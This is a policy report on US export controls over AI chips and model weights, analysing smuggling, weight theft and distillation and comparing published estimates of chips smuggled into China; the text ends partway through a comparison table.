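# Export controls on AI chips and model data when private companies' security is weak

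## What the export controls cover and what they are for

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how to particular places or people without the government's permission. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to keep those chips from China. In 2025 and 2026 it tried to extend them to AI models. Private companies do most of the checking. Chip makers ask who their customers are, data centers ask who rents their machines, and AI developers decide which employees may access a model and how well to guard it. The controls' effectiveness therefore depends a good deal on how carefully those companies work.

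### Chips, training and weights

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. Developers set them through training, in which a program repeatedly makes predictions about text, images or other data, measures its error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. The weights then stay fixed, and running the model means using them to compute an answer to a question. Running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training, but a company with millions of users needs many chips in total.

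In this report, "model data" means a model's weights together with the training code, designs and technical know-how behind them. Chips and weights leak in different ways. Chips are physical objects, only a few firms can make the best ones, and smugglers gain only as many as they move. Weights are a computer file, so anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The owner still has the original and may never notice the copying.

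US rules measure a chip's speed in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip released in 2022, does roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little under 16,000. Analysts often count in H100-equivalents instead, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. A threshold of 12 million TPP in the newest rule equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

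Both units leave out memory speed. Nvidia's later H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, which helps considerably in running large models, so two stocks of chips with equal H100-equivalents may not be equally useful. Officials took memory into account when they relaxed the policy on some chips for China in January 2026, setting a ceiling on memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second) as well as on TPP (21,000) (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

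### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled items and specifies which destinations require an export license for each. A license authorizes a particular export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. The Act also lets BIS put a rule into force without first seeking public comment, and the January 2026 revision took effect the day it was published.

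Whether a license requirement amounts to a ban depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial," BIS refuses by default. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that presumption as having effectively barred high-end AI chips from China. Under "case-by-case" review, an applicant has a real chance of approval. BIS can therefore open or close a trade without changing the license requirement.

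The country group that matters most here is Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The chip rules treat Macau the same way. Since November 2023, the license requirement has also applied to any firm that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in one of these places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this was still the case, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

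Most advanced chips come from factories outside the United States, above all in Taiwan, and BIS relies on its foreign direct product rules to control them. A chip made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if its makers used certain US technology or software, or a plant that is itself a product of that technology or software. Nearly every advanced factory depends on American tools, so the rules can apply to most advanced chips made abroad.

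In addition to the rules for countries, the Entity List names foreign organizations that may not receive controlled items without a license. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all, and told foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) that they would also need a license to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A listed company can get around the list by trading under another name. BIS wrote a rule to cover listed firms' affiliates automatically but suspended it for a year from November 2025, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) records a further extension of the suspension.

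BIS cannot follow every server to its final location, so much of the law depends on what the seller knew. "Knowledge" in the regulations includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a violation will occur. A seller who notices warning signs, or "red flags", has to resolve them before shipping. Morgan Lewis concludes from recent enforcement cases that a buyer's signed promise will not protect a seller when other facts suggest that the promise is false. This standard is demanding for an honest and careful company, but its effect on a company that would rather not look closely depends largely on what prosecutors can later prove the company saw.

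An export can take place without anything crossing a border. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company exports controlled technology or source code by releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*). Foreign persons are, roughly, people who are not citizens, permanent residents, or refugees. If an engineer on a work visa in California reads a controlled chip design, the law treats the design as exported to the engineer's home country, and the employer may need a license before sharing it. AI companies employ many such people, so a control on model data would also restrict which employees may see which files.

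### From October 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls this the biggest shift in decades in US policy on exporting technology to China. Chip designers, including Nvidia, responded with products that performed just below the limits. In October 2023, BIS tightened the limits to cover those products, extended the license requirement to countries in the Middle East, and added the headquarters test.

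In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS greatly expanded the controls with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and for orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. It also introduced the first license requirement for the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing, as Kharon reported, that it "would have stifled American innovation" and had damaged relations with dozens of countries.

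No replacement came for eighteen months. Reuters links that gap to the growth of data centers in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, though not the company's best. On 15 January 2026, BIS implemented this by changing its policy on license applications for the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions on supply, testing and the screening of users.

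The government then briefly extended export controls to AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter saying it needed a license to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline the same day. Commerce eased the order two weeks later and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

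BIS's most recent change took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the customer is American-owned. It also requires licenses for chips anywhere that supply large amounts of rented computing power to firms headquartered in China. (Under an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI when referring to the same chips.) The change formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its license requirement for model weights (National Law Review, 2026). Chips are now covered by many rules, but no standing control written for model weights remains. Weights are still subject to the general law on technology and software, and BIS can still send a company a letter like the one Anthropic received.

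### What officials want, and how to test it

Officials have given several reasons for the controls, and their emphasis has shifted. One reason is to deny China's military the benefit of advanced computing. BIS described the October 2023 rules as restricting China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". In the November 2026 rule, it listed the uses it feared: better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation.

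The controls are also meant to preserve the American lead in technology. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the controls of December 2024 were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. BIS cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" even in the January 2026 rule that opened the Chinese market to the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, argued in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the chip under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Critics told Reuters that the sales would erode the American lead and help China's armed forces. Both sides want to preserve the lead but disagree about how sales affect it. Sales earn American companies money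 and keep customers attached to their products, but they also give Chinese buyers computing power, and which effect is larger is a question of fact.

The third reason is that some AI capabilities are dangerous in anyone's hands, not only China's. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the AI Diffusion Rule as an attempt to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while letting trustworthy buyers have it. The Anthropic letter followed a warning that users could bypass the safeguards on a model that could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

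Aims this general are hard to check, but each points to something that one can at least try to measure.

*Computing power denied* is the computing power that Chinese users would have had without the controls but do not have now. Counting the chips that BIS refused to license would overstate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese firms would have bought a million H100-equivalents in a year without the controls. If they still obtained 300,000 through smuggling, renting and licensed purchases, and Chinese factories made an extra 200,000 because the controls had created a market for them, the controls denied 500,000.

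*Months gained* is the number of months the controls add to Chinese developers' lag behind American ones. It may be smaller than the gap between the best models on each side, since some gap might exist without the controls. If Chinese models are eight months behind and would have been five months behind under free trade, the controls gained three months.

*Capability withheld* refers to whether a particular actor still lacks a particular ability, such as writing working attacks on software that nobody knew was vulnerable. For any one actor and ability, the answer is close to yes or no and can change in a day.

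A policy can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. Denying China half a million chips may add few months to the lead if Chinese engineers learn to train with less, or if they pool the chips they have in one or two companies. A lead of several months withholds a capability only until the follower catches up. The theft of one set of weights can transfer a capability at once while hardly changing the count of chips. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so a military could get what it wants from a small stock of hardware even while the country as a whole is badly short.

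### Four ways out, and who stands guard

The simplest way to evade a chip control is diversion, or moving a chip from its declared buyer or location to a forbidden one. Diversion across a border is smuggling. Servers full of chips travel through third countries and intermediary companies. The companies positioned to prevent this are the chip designers (Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD), the firms that build chips into servers, the distributors, and the data centers that take delivery. Nvidia's defenders told Reuters that it cannot track all its products after selling them. This is a fair point when chips are resold many times, but it is less convincing when the chips go to a large first buyer. Foundries are positioned to prevent a variant of diversion in which a designer hides who owns it and orders advanced chips made for a forbidden user. BIS set out checks for foundries and for the companies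 that package finished chips in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

Chinese users can also lawfully access chips through licensed sales or rental. The government decides whether to license a sale, but it relies on the exporter's certifications and on the Chinese buyer, who has to screen the people using the chips over a network. With rental, or "remote access", Chinese users run their work on chips that stay in a data center abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS advised for years that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top importers of AI chips. Data center operators are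 supposed to vet rental customers, but they also depend on those customers for income.

Someone who steals model data doesn't need the victim's chips, though they still need some chips to run the model. The thief may be an outsider who breaks into a network or an employee authorized to open the file. In both cases, it is up to the AI developer and any cloud company that stores its weights to protect them. The American government has set no general standard for how strong that protection must be, and a theft involves no shipment or license application that might alert BIS.

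The last route is distillation, which doesn't require taking the weights. A developer puts a large number of questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers, which passes on some of the original's abilities. Only the company that sells access and its resellers guard against this, and they have to spot such a customer among millions of ordinary ones. After the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, there were reports that officials feared distillation by a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this account had a single source, and that Anthropic said officials never raised the matter. He adds that export law is settled on sending a file abroad, but that it is much less clear what a company exports when its model answers a question.

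## How leaks and theft weaken a control in theory

A smuggler needs another supplier, another set of false papers and another shipment for each new batch of chips, but a thief has to steal a model's weights only once, and further copies cost almost nothing. Economists call a chip a rival good, because only one person can use it at a time, and they call information non-rival. Smuggling therefore weakens a chip control gradually, whereas a single theft can defeat a control on a particular model. Easy copying also made it harder for the United States to control exports of encryption software in the 1990s.

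A chip control can still do much of its job when some chips are smuggled, because each chip it stops reduces the computing power that smuggling provides. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, proposes chips that need periodic authorization to keep working. The aim is to reduce the number of smuggled chips that function, with no claim of perfect security. Partial success is a poor standard for model weights, however. If a company blocks nine attempts to steal its weights but not the tenth, it has lost the model, and blocking the first nine only delayed the loss.

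Officials can seize smuggled chips, but they cannot reliably take back a file. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He says that verifying that every copy of a model is gone remains an unsolved problem. The owner's main protection after a theft is that models become outdated quickly. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that China would gain little from stealing GPT-4, then a leading model, without the methods behind it. Models that anyone can download have since overtaken GPT-4.

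### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. Suppose a rival country would hold 400 units of computing power without controls and holds 100 with them. The controls deny it 300 of the 400 units, or 75%. If smugglers then bring in 50 units, the rival holds 150 and the controls deny it 250, or 62.5%. Each further smuggled unit lowers that share by a quarter of a percentage point, and it reaches zero once smugglers have brought in 300 units in all.

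Suppose the rival, whose own best model is eight months behind, also steals the leading American model. The gap falls to zero on the day of the theft. The American developer finishes a new model every four months, so the gap grows to four months with the next model and back to eight with the one after that. By then the rival's own engineers have reached the level of the stolen model, so the theft no longer helps. If the rival keeps access to the developer's network and copies every new model as it appears, the gap stays at zero for as long as the access lasts.

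The rival still has the same number of chips. If one unit can run 1,000 copies of the model, the rival can run 150,000 copies, or 37.5% of the 400,000 it could have run without controls. It also can't use those chips to train its own model while they run copies.

The theft doesn't change how much computing power the control denies the rival, but it temporarily wipes out the months the control had gained. It also gives the rival any capability that needs only a few copies of the model. According to Barnett, a cluster of a few chips can run a frontier model, so even the rival's original 100 units would probably have been plenty for one team of hackers.

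A theft also cannot close a larger gap than the one that exists. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by about half a year, so for now a stolen American model would move a Chinese developer ahead by months. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage, but that would require a larger American lead than the recent one.

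The example assumes that the stolen model does not help the rival build its next one. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of how AI might develop, supposes that stolen weights could speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. If the rival's engineers worked 50% faster, they would match the stolen model after a little over five months instead of eight. If the leader's pace stayed the same, the gap would then shrink by half a month every month. How long the damage from a theft lasts therefore depends heavily on how much AI models contribute to AI research.

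### What there is to steal

Andrew Lohn leads a team studying AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission on 30 April 2026, he named four things China may want to steal: model weights, algorithms, the tacit knowledge needed for training, and chips.

Algorithms here are the methods developers use to get more ability out of the same chips. A thief can apply a stolen method to every later model. If the method lets each chip do three times as much training, the rival's 150 units do the work of 450, more than the 400 it would have had under free trade with the old method. By this measure, one leak has cancelled the chip controls. Aschenbrenner reasoned similarly. He guessed that the controls raised Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold, thought American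 companies were leaking algorithmic gains of the same size, and expected future secrets to be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power.

But a rival with both the stolen method and 400 units would have had the equivalent of 1,200, so the controls still deny it 62.5% of what it could have had. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing for tighter controls, makes the general point that better algorithms multiply computing power and do not replace it. Both calculations are right, but they apply to different aims. A stolen method can get the rival past a fixed level of ability that the controls were meant to stop it from reaching. It does much less to help the rival catch a leader who has the same method and far more chips. The value of any particular secret is also very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given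 ability by anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

Tacit knowledge is what experienced engineers know and have mostly never written down. Lohn's example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on chips. Building one is difficult even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes teams of engineers with decades of experience. A thief who wants that knowledge usually has to recruit people, which is slower than copying files. Lohn warns that this protection is weakening because companies are now creating digital records of how they work for AI systems to use.

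### China's motives

Lohn thinks China has mixed incentives to steal American AI. He says American companies are racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while Chinese companies compete for wide adoption by offering free models that are cheap to develop and good enough for many uses. China therefore has less need of the very best model. Beijing also has reasons to avoid American technology, since a foreign supplier could cut it off in a crisis and a foreign model might carry its designers' worldview or hidden triggers. China's internet censorship system blocks American AI services. Lohn also noted that the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any of the advanced chips that Washington had recently made available.

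Other motives for theft have grown stronger now that the best models give an advantage in finding software flaws. When Lohn testified, Anthropic had released Mythos only to selected partners, and he said China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. A strict government control that kept a model off the market would likewise give outsiders a reason to steal it. AI companies also hold long lists of newly found vulnerabilities, which attackers would want even if they had no interest in the model.

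In his testimony, Lohn concludes that China is taking steps to acquire expertise, hardware and models, despite its own restrictions on American products. This is an analyst's interpretation of Chinese behavior, much of which has more than one possible explanation. For instance, China could be declining to buy American chips because it is confident in its own suppliers or because it fears depending on American ones.

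### The "weakest link" argument

Aschenbrenner wrote that America's investment and talent would count for nothing if China could steal the weights or the key algorithms. A later article in War on the Rocks (2025) also argued that export controls and companies' own incentives to be careful are not enough. Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the lead chip controls help to build depends on safeguarding the models. Aschenbrenner called the controls prescient and wanted much better security as well. He did not go on to argue, as one easily could, that chip controls are pointless and only cost American firms sales while company security is weak.

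Chip controls can still constrain a rival when model security is weak, because they limit its computing power, while security protects the models themselves. In the worked example, the rival has stolen the best model in the world but still has 62.5% less computing power than it would otherwise have. The weakest-link argument does hold when the aim is to keep one capability from an actor who already has enough chips to use it. If a foreign intelligence agency wants a model for hacking, for instance, nearly all the protection comes from the developer's security, and chip controls add very little.

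The argument also holds only if theft can be repeated. In *AI 2027*, China holds about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its spies expect that they may get only one chance at the weights before security tightens. They succeed, and their engineers then scramble to get the model running efficiently. The story is a coherent example of a theft that works while the shortage of chips still hurts, though it isn't evidence of what would happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a theft could go unnoticed.

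Even if weak security did undo most of the benefit of chip controls, that could be as much a reason to improve security as to drop the controls. The choice depends on how much each option would cost and how well it would work, neither of which can be inferred from the chain analogy.

### Whether scarcity encourages theft

Another objection is that chip controls provoke the thefts that undermine them. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, describes a loop in which controls make foreign chips scarce, so Chinese firms rely more on domestic ones, which local governments subsidize. One Beijing development zone, for example, repays 40% of a firm's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it does not. Firms that depend on this support have a stronger reason to pursue the state's priorities. To qualify for more, they acquire capabilities by every available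 route, including distillation, which leads Washington to call for tighter controls.

Sun writes about distillation, so applying his loop to break-ins and bribed employees is an inference. He also acknowledges that distillation may simply be opportunistic, because American models are easy to access, and that the loop would break down if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models.

There are good reasons to doubt that the controls have a large effect on theft. Lohn traces Chinese cyber-espionage against American targets back more than twenty years, and the theft of technology companies' intellectual property to Operation Aurora in 2009, long before the chip controls. A shortage of chips also strengthens the incentive to steal a model, because the thief avoids having to train one, but weakens it because he can run fewer copies. In the example, the rival can run 150,000 copies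 of the stolen model with controls and could have run 400,000 without them.

The same tension appears in distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that distillation lets Chinese developers use fewer of their scarce chips, because American machines generate the training data. Anthropic replies, in effect, that a developer still needs some minimum computing power to distill well, so a tighter limit would hamper distillation too. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and has an interest in this conclusion, but both claims can be true.

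Beijing caused some of the scarcity itself. According to Lawfare, the government discouraged Chinese AI developers from buying the H200 to steer demand toward domestic chips. Looser American controls would not remove that part of the shortage, or any motive to steal that comes from it. Measuring how much the controls add to the motive would require comparing attempted thefts before and after October 2022, but victims don't detect or report every attempt.

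### Computing power after a theft

If a rival has the same model as the leader, the number of chips on each side matters more, because it is the main advantage left. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim argued that a country short of chips can still train one excellent model, just as a country with few production lines can still make one flagship product. But it cannot run that model as widely, support as many developers or try as many ideas. Heim compared AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on the available computing power. He put the American advantage at roughly ten to one, although the shares in his chart, 77% against 12%, give a ratio closer to six to one. He was discussing models that China trains for itself, but the reasoning applies equally to a stolen one.

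Chinese developers' experience supports him. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that after Zhipu AI released its GLM 4.7 model, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it had to cap new sign-ups for its coding service at 20% of the earlier daily number. Zhipu owned the model and had published the weights, but it lacked the chips to serve everyone. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights, warns that a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost". That is true of copying the file but not of answering millions of users. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* adds that the computing power used to run models matters more with newer methods, such as having models reason at length before answering.

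Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues against relying on chip controls because smuggling makes them hard to enforce and developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it released a strong model at a far lower price than its American competitors. The paper adds that the country that gains most from AI may be the one that spreads it through its economy fastest, often with smaller models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also describes China as competing through cheap, widely deployed models close to the frontier.

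The point about spreading AI partly supports Heim, since serving a whole economy takes many chips even if each model is small. The point about efficiency is harder to answer. An American company can use the same methods on more chips, but that helps only if the extra computing power is still useful. If a modest model is good enough for most work, a tenfold advantage in chips may bring much less than a tenfold advantage in results. The advantage lasts if the value of AI keeps growing with the number of copies at work or the number of research experiments a company can run.

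CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which defends the controls, concludes that they can still play a critical role if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC from supplying a viable Chinese alternative.

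## Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China. Smugglers disguise their shipments, chip companies often lose track of a product after the first sale, and Chinese law reportedly limits what BIS can investigate inside the country. Every published total therefore starts from cases that journalists, prosecutors or researchers happened to find. Some researchers divide the number of chips in known cases by the share of smuggling they think has been detected. Others multiply the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. A few count only the chips named in contracts and customs records, accepting that they miss most of the trade.

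If between 38 and 150 sellers each move between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, multiplying the two low figures gives about 8,000 chips and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. Both inputs would have to be extreme at once to produce either total, so researchers run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from its likely range, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and a 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The interval reflects how unsure the researchers are about their inputs, so if they have misjudged an input, the interval will be wrong too.

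### The CNAS estimate for 2024

*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) forecast that only hundreds of banned chips would reach China that year. It estimated that smugglers could bring in about 5,500 in 2025 if they tried to work on a large scale and met no new countermeasures, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. The low forecast for 2023 was reasonable, since the policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. By mid-2024, however, The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

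Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used these and similar reports to estimate, in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, they had given even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024, about one-eleventh of their later estimate. Since nobody knows the true number, the comparison mainly shows how much such estimates change when new reports appear.

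Most of the estimate comes from a route in which many shell companies buy small batches from resellers abroad. Press reports had found about 70 sellers in China openly advertising banned Nvidia chips, and the Wall Street Journal verified 25 of them. CNAS allowed for roughly half or double the 70, so it used a range of 38 to 150 sellers. It then assumed that each seller moved between 17 and 1,000 chips a month on average.

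The result depends heavily on the assumed number of chips per seller. The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month per seller, which gives about 117,000 chips a year, not far from the published median. But the news reports that CNAS collected suggested an average of about 200 chips a year per seller, and 70 sellers at that rate would move only 14,000. CNAS had reason to assume a higher rate, because there were known single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and the biggest smugglers are probably good at avoiding reporters. It also acknowledged that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, which would push the estimate too high.

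The other route in the model involves real cloud companies in Southeast or South Asia that buy chips in bulk and send some of them to China. CNAS assumed that one to ten such companies each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverted 40 to 99% of them. It gave a 75% chance that smugglers relied only on shell companies, a 20% chance that they used both routes, and a 5% chance that neither description was right. CNAS also warned that it had focused on how large-scale smuggling could succeed, and so had probably understated how difficult such smuggling is.

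CNAS had one rough check, based on searches of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 57 listings for servers containing banned chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives about 98,000 chips. But some listings may be fake, several brokers may be advertising the same chips, and large buyers probably never use these sites. CNAS treated the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

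CNAS calculates that, if the median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 (range 1 to 40%) and 6% of its capacity for running models (range 1 to 30%). The training share is higher because China was still legally buying the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to meet the US limits, which runs models well but does relatively few calculations per second.

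### Epoch AI's two calculations

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and makes two estimates, one based on diversion from legitimate supply chains and the other on resale to buyers in China. The two should agree because a smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

Epoch AI added up the diversion cases in indictments and investigative reports from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The total was about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power. One is the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers, for which US prosecutors have charged several Supermicro employees. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them when it inventoried the company's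 sites.

Epoch AI assumed that anywhere from zero to all of the 50,000 missing chips were diverted to China. The actual number is still unknown. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the Justice Department has taken over the investigation of Megaspeed. For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumed that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion reached China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth there, during April and May 2025, but it also alleges that brokers diverted most of the servers.

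Epoch AI then reduced the total by about a fifth to allow for false or exaggerated reports, and divided the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks has been discovered. It put that share at about 25%, with a range of 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a note. The estimate draws on studies which found that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is discovered. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling should be discovered more often than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

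The estimate depends heavily on the guess about what share of smuggling has been detected. In a rough calculation, the midpoints of the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed, plus the smaller cases, add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents, or 153,000 after the cut for false reports. If a quarter of smuggling has been detected, the total is about 610,000. If only a tenth has, it is 1.5 million, and if four-fifths has, it is 190,000. Learning whether Megaspeed diverted all 50,000 missing chips or none would move the total by only about 30% either way. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost the same spread that the detection rate produces alone.

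To estimate resale, Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their sales in 2024. For 2025, when there was less reporting on sellers, it widened the range for their number to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, after the United States restricted the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips in those months, nearly $400 million of it through one seller. Finally, Epoch AI scaled up the total, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through brokers whom reporters could find. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

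The combined median is 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is close to the resale figure, even though Epoch AI gave more weight to diversion, because the simulation averages a random result from each method and both methods include a small chance of very large totals. For example, if each method were equally likely to give 300, 500 or 1,300, both medians would be 500, but the median of the nine possible averages would be 800. Averaging also makes extreme results rarer, because both methods have to produce them at once.

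Averaging in this way narrows the interval more than the evidence justifies if both methods err in the same direction, which is quite possible. Several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and the chips that the Financial Times described may overlap with those in the Supermicro indictment. Another way to combine the methods would be to pick one at random for each run of the simulation. The median would then fall between 530,000 and 700,000, and the interval would be about as wide as each method's own.

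The median estimate is that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power. The low estimate is about a fifth, and the high estimate is more than half.

### What contracts and customs records reveal

C4ADS, an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, looks for named shipments instead. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, the average price in the university contracts, those shipments would contain roughly 450 chips.

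These numbers are far smaller than the modeled ones mainly because C4ADS counts only chips named in a document. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) explains that buyers often hide chips in large orders covering many products. Private AI developers, which want far more chips than universities, also don't publish their contracts as universities do. Customs records are even less likely to reveal careful smugglers, some of whom label their shipments as tea or toys. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and it does not estimate the rest.

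A contract doesn't always prove smuggling either. The fact sheet cites a state research institute that bought four A100s, a chip China could import legally until October 2022. The seller was not an authorized Nvidia distributor, but it could have bought old stock inside China. The fact sheet also cites a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two data-center chips and ten gaming cards that had not yet led to a purchase.

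The shipment total can also depend on a single buyer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. The article wrongly counts all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's imports as chips that reached China. C4ADS gives that sum only as the total Megaspeed imported, and Nvidia found most of the processors in the company's data centers.

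Procurement records are much more useful for identifying buyers than for estimating how many chips are smuggled. In 2024, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for the New York Times and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers, some of them on the Entity List. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, traced 374 companies through more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. He concluded that the controls had caused shortages and friction but had not stopped the Chinese military from getting advanced American chips.

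### Comparing the figures

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds a separate simulation for 2025, and Epoch AI splits its own total by year.

| Source | Period | What it measures | Median or count | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 | About 17,000 to 772,000 |
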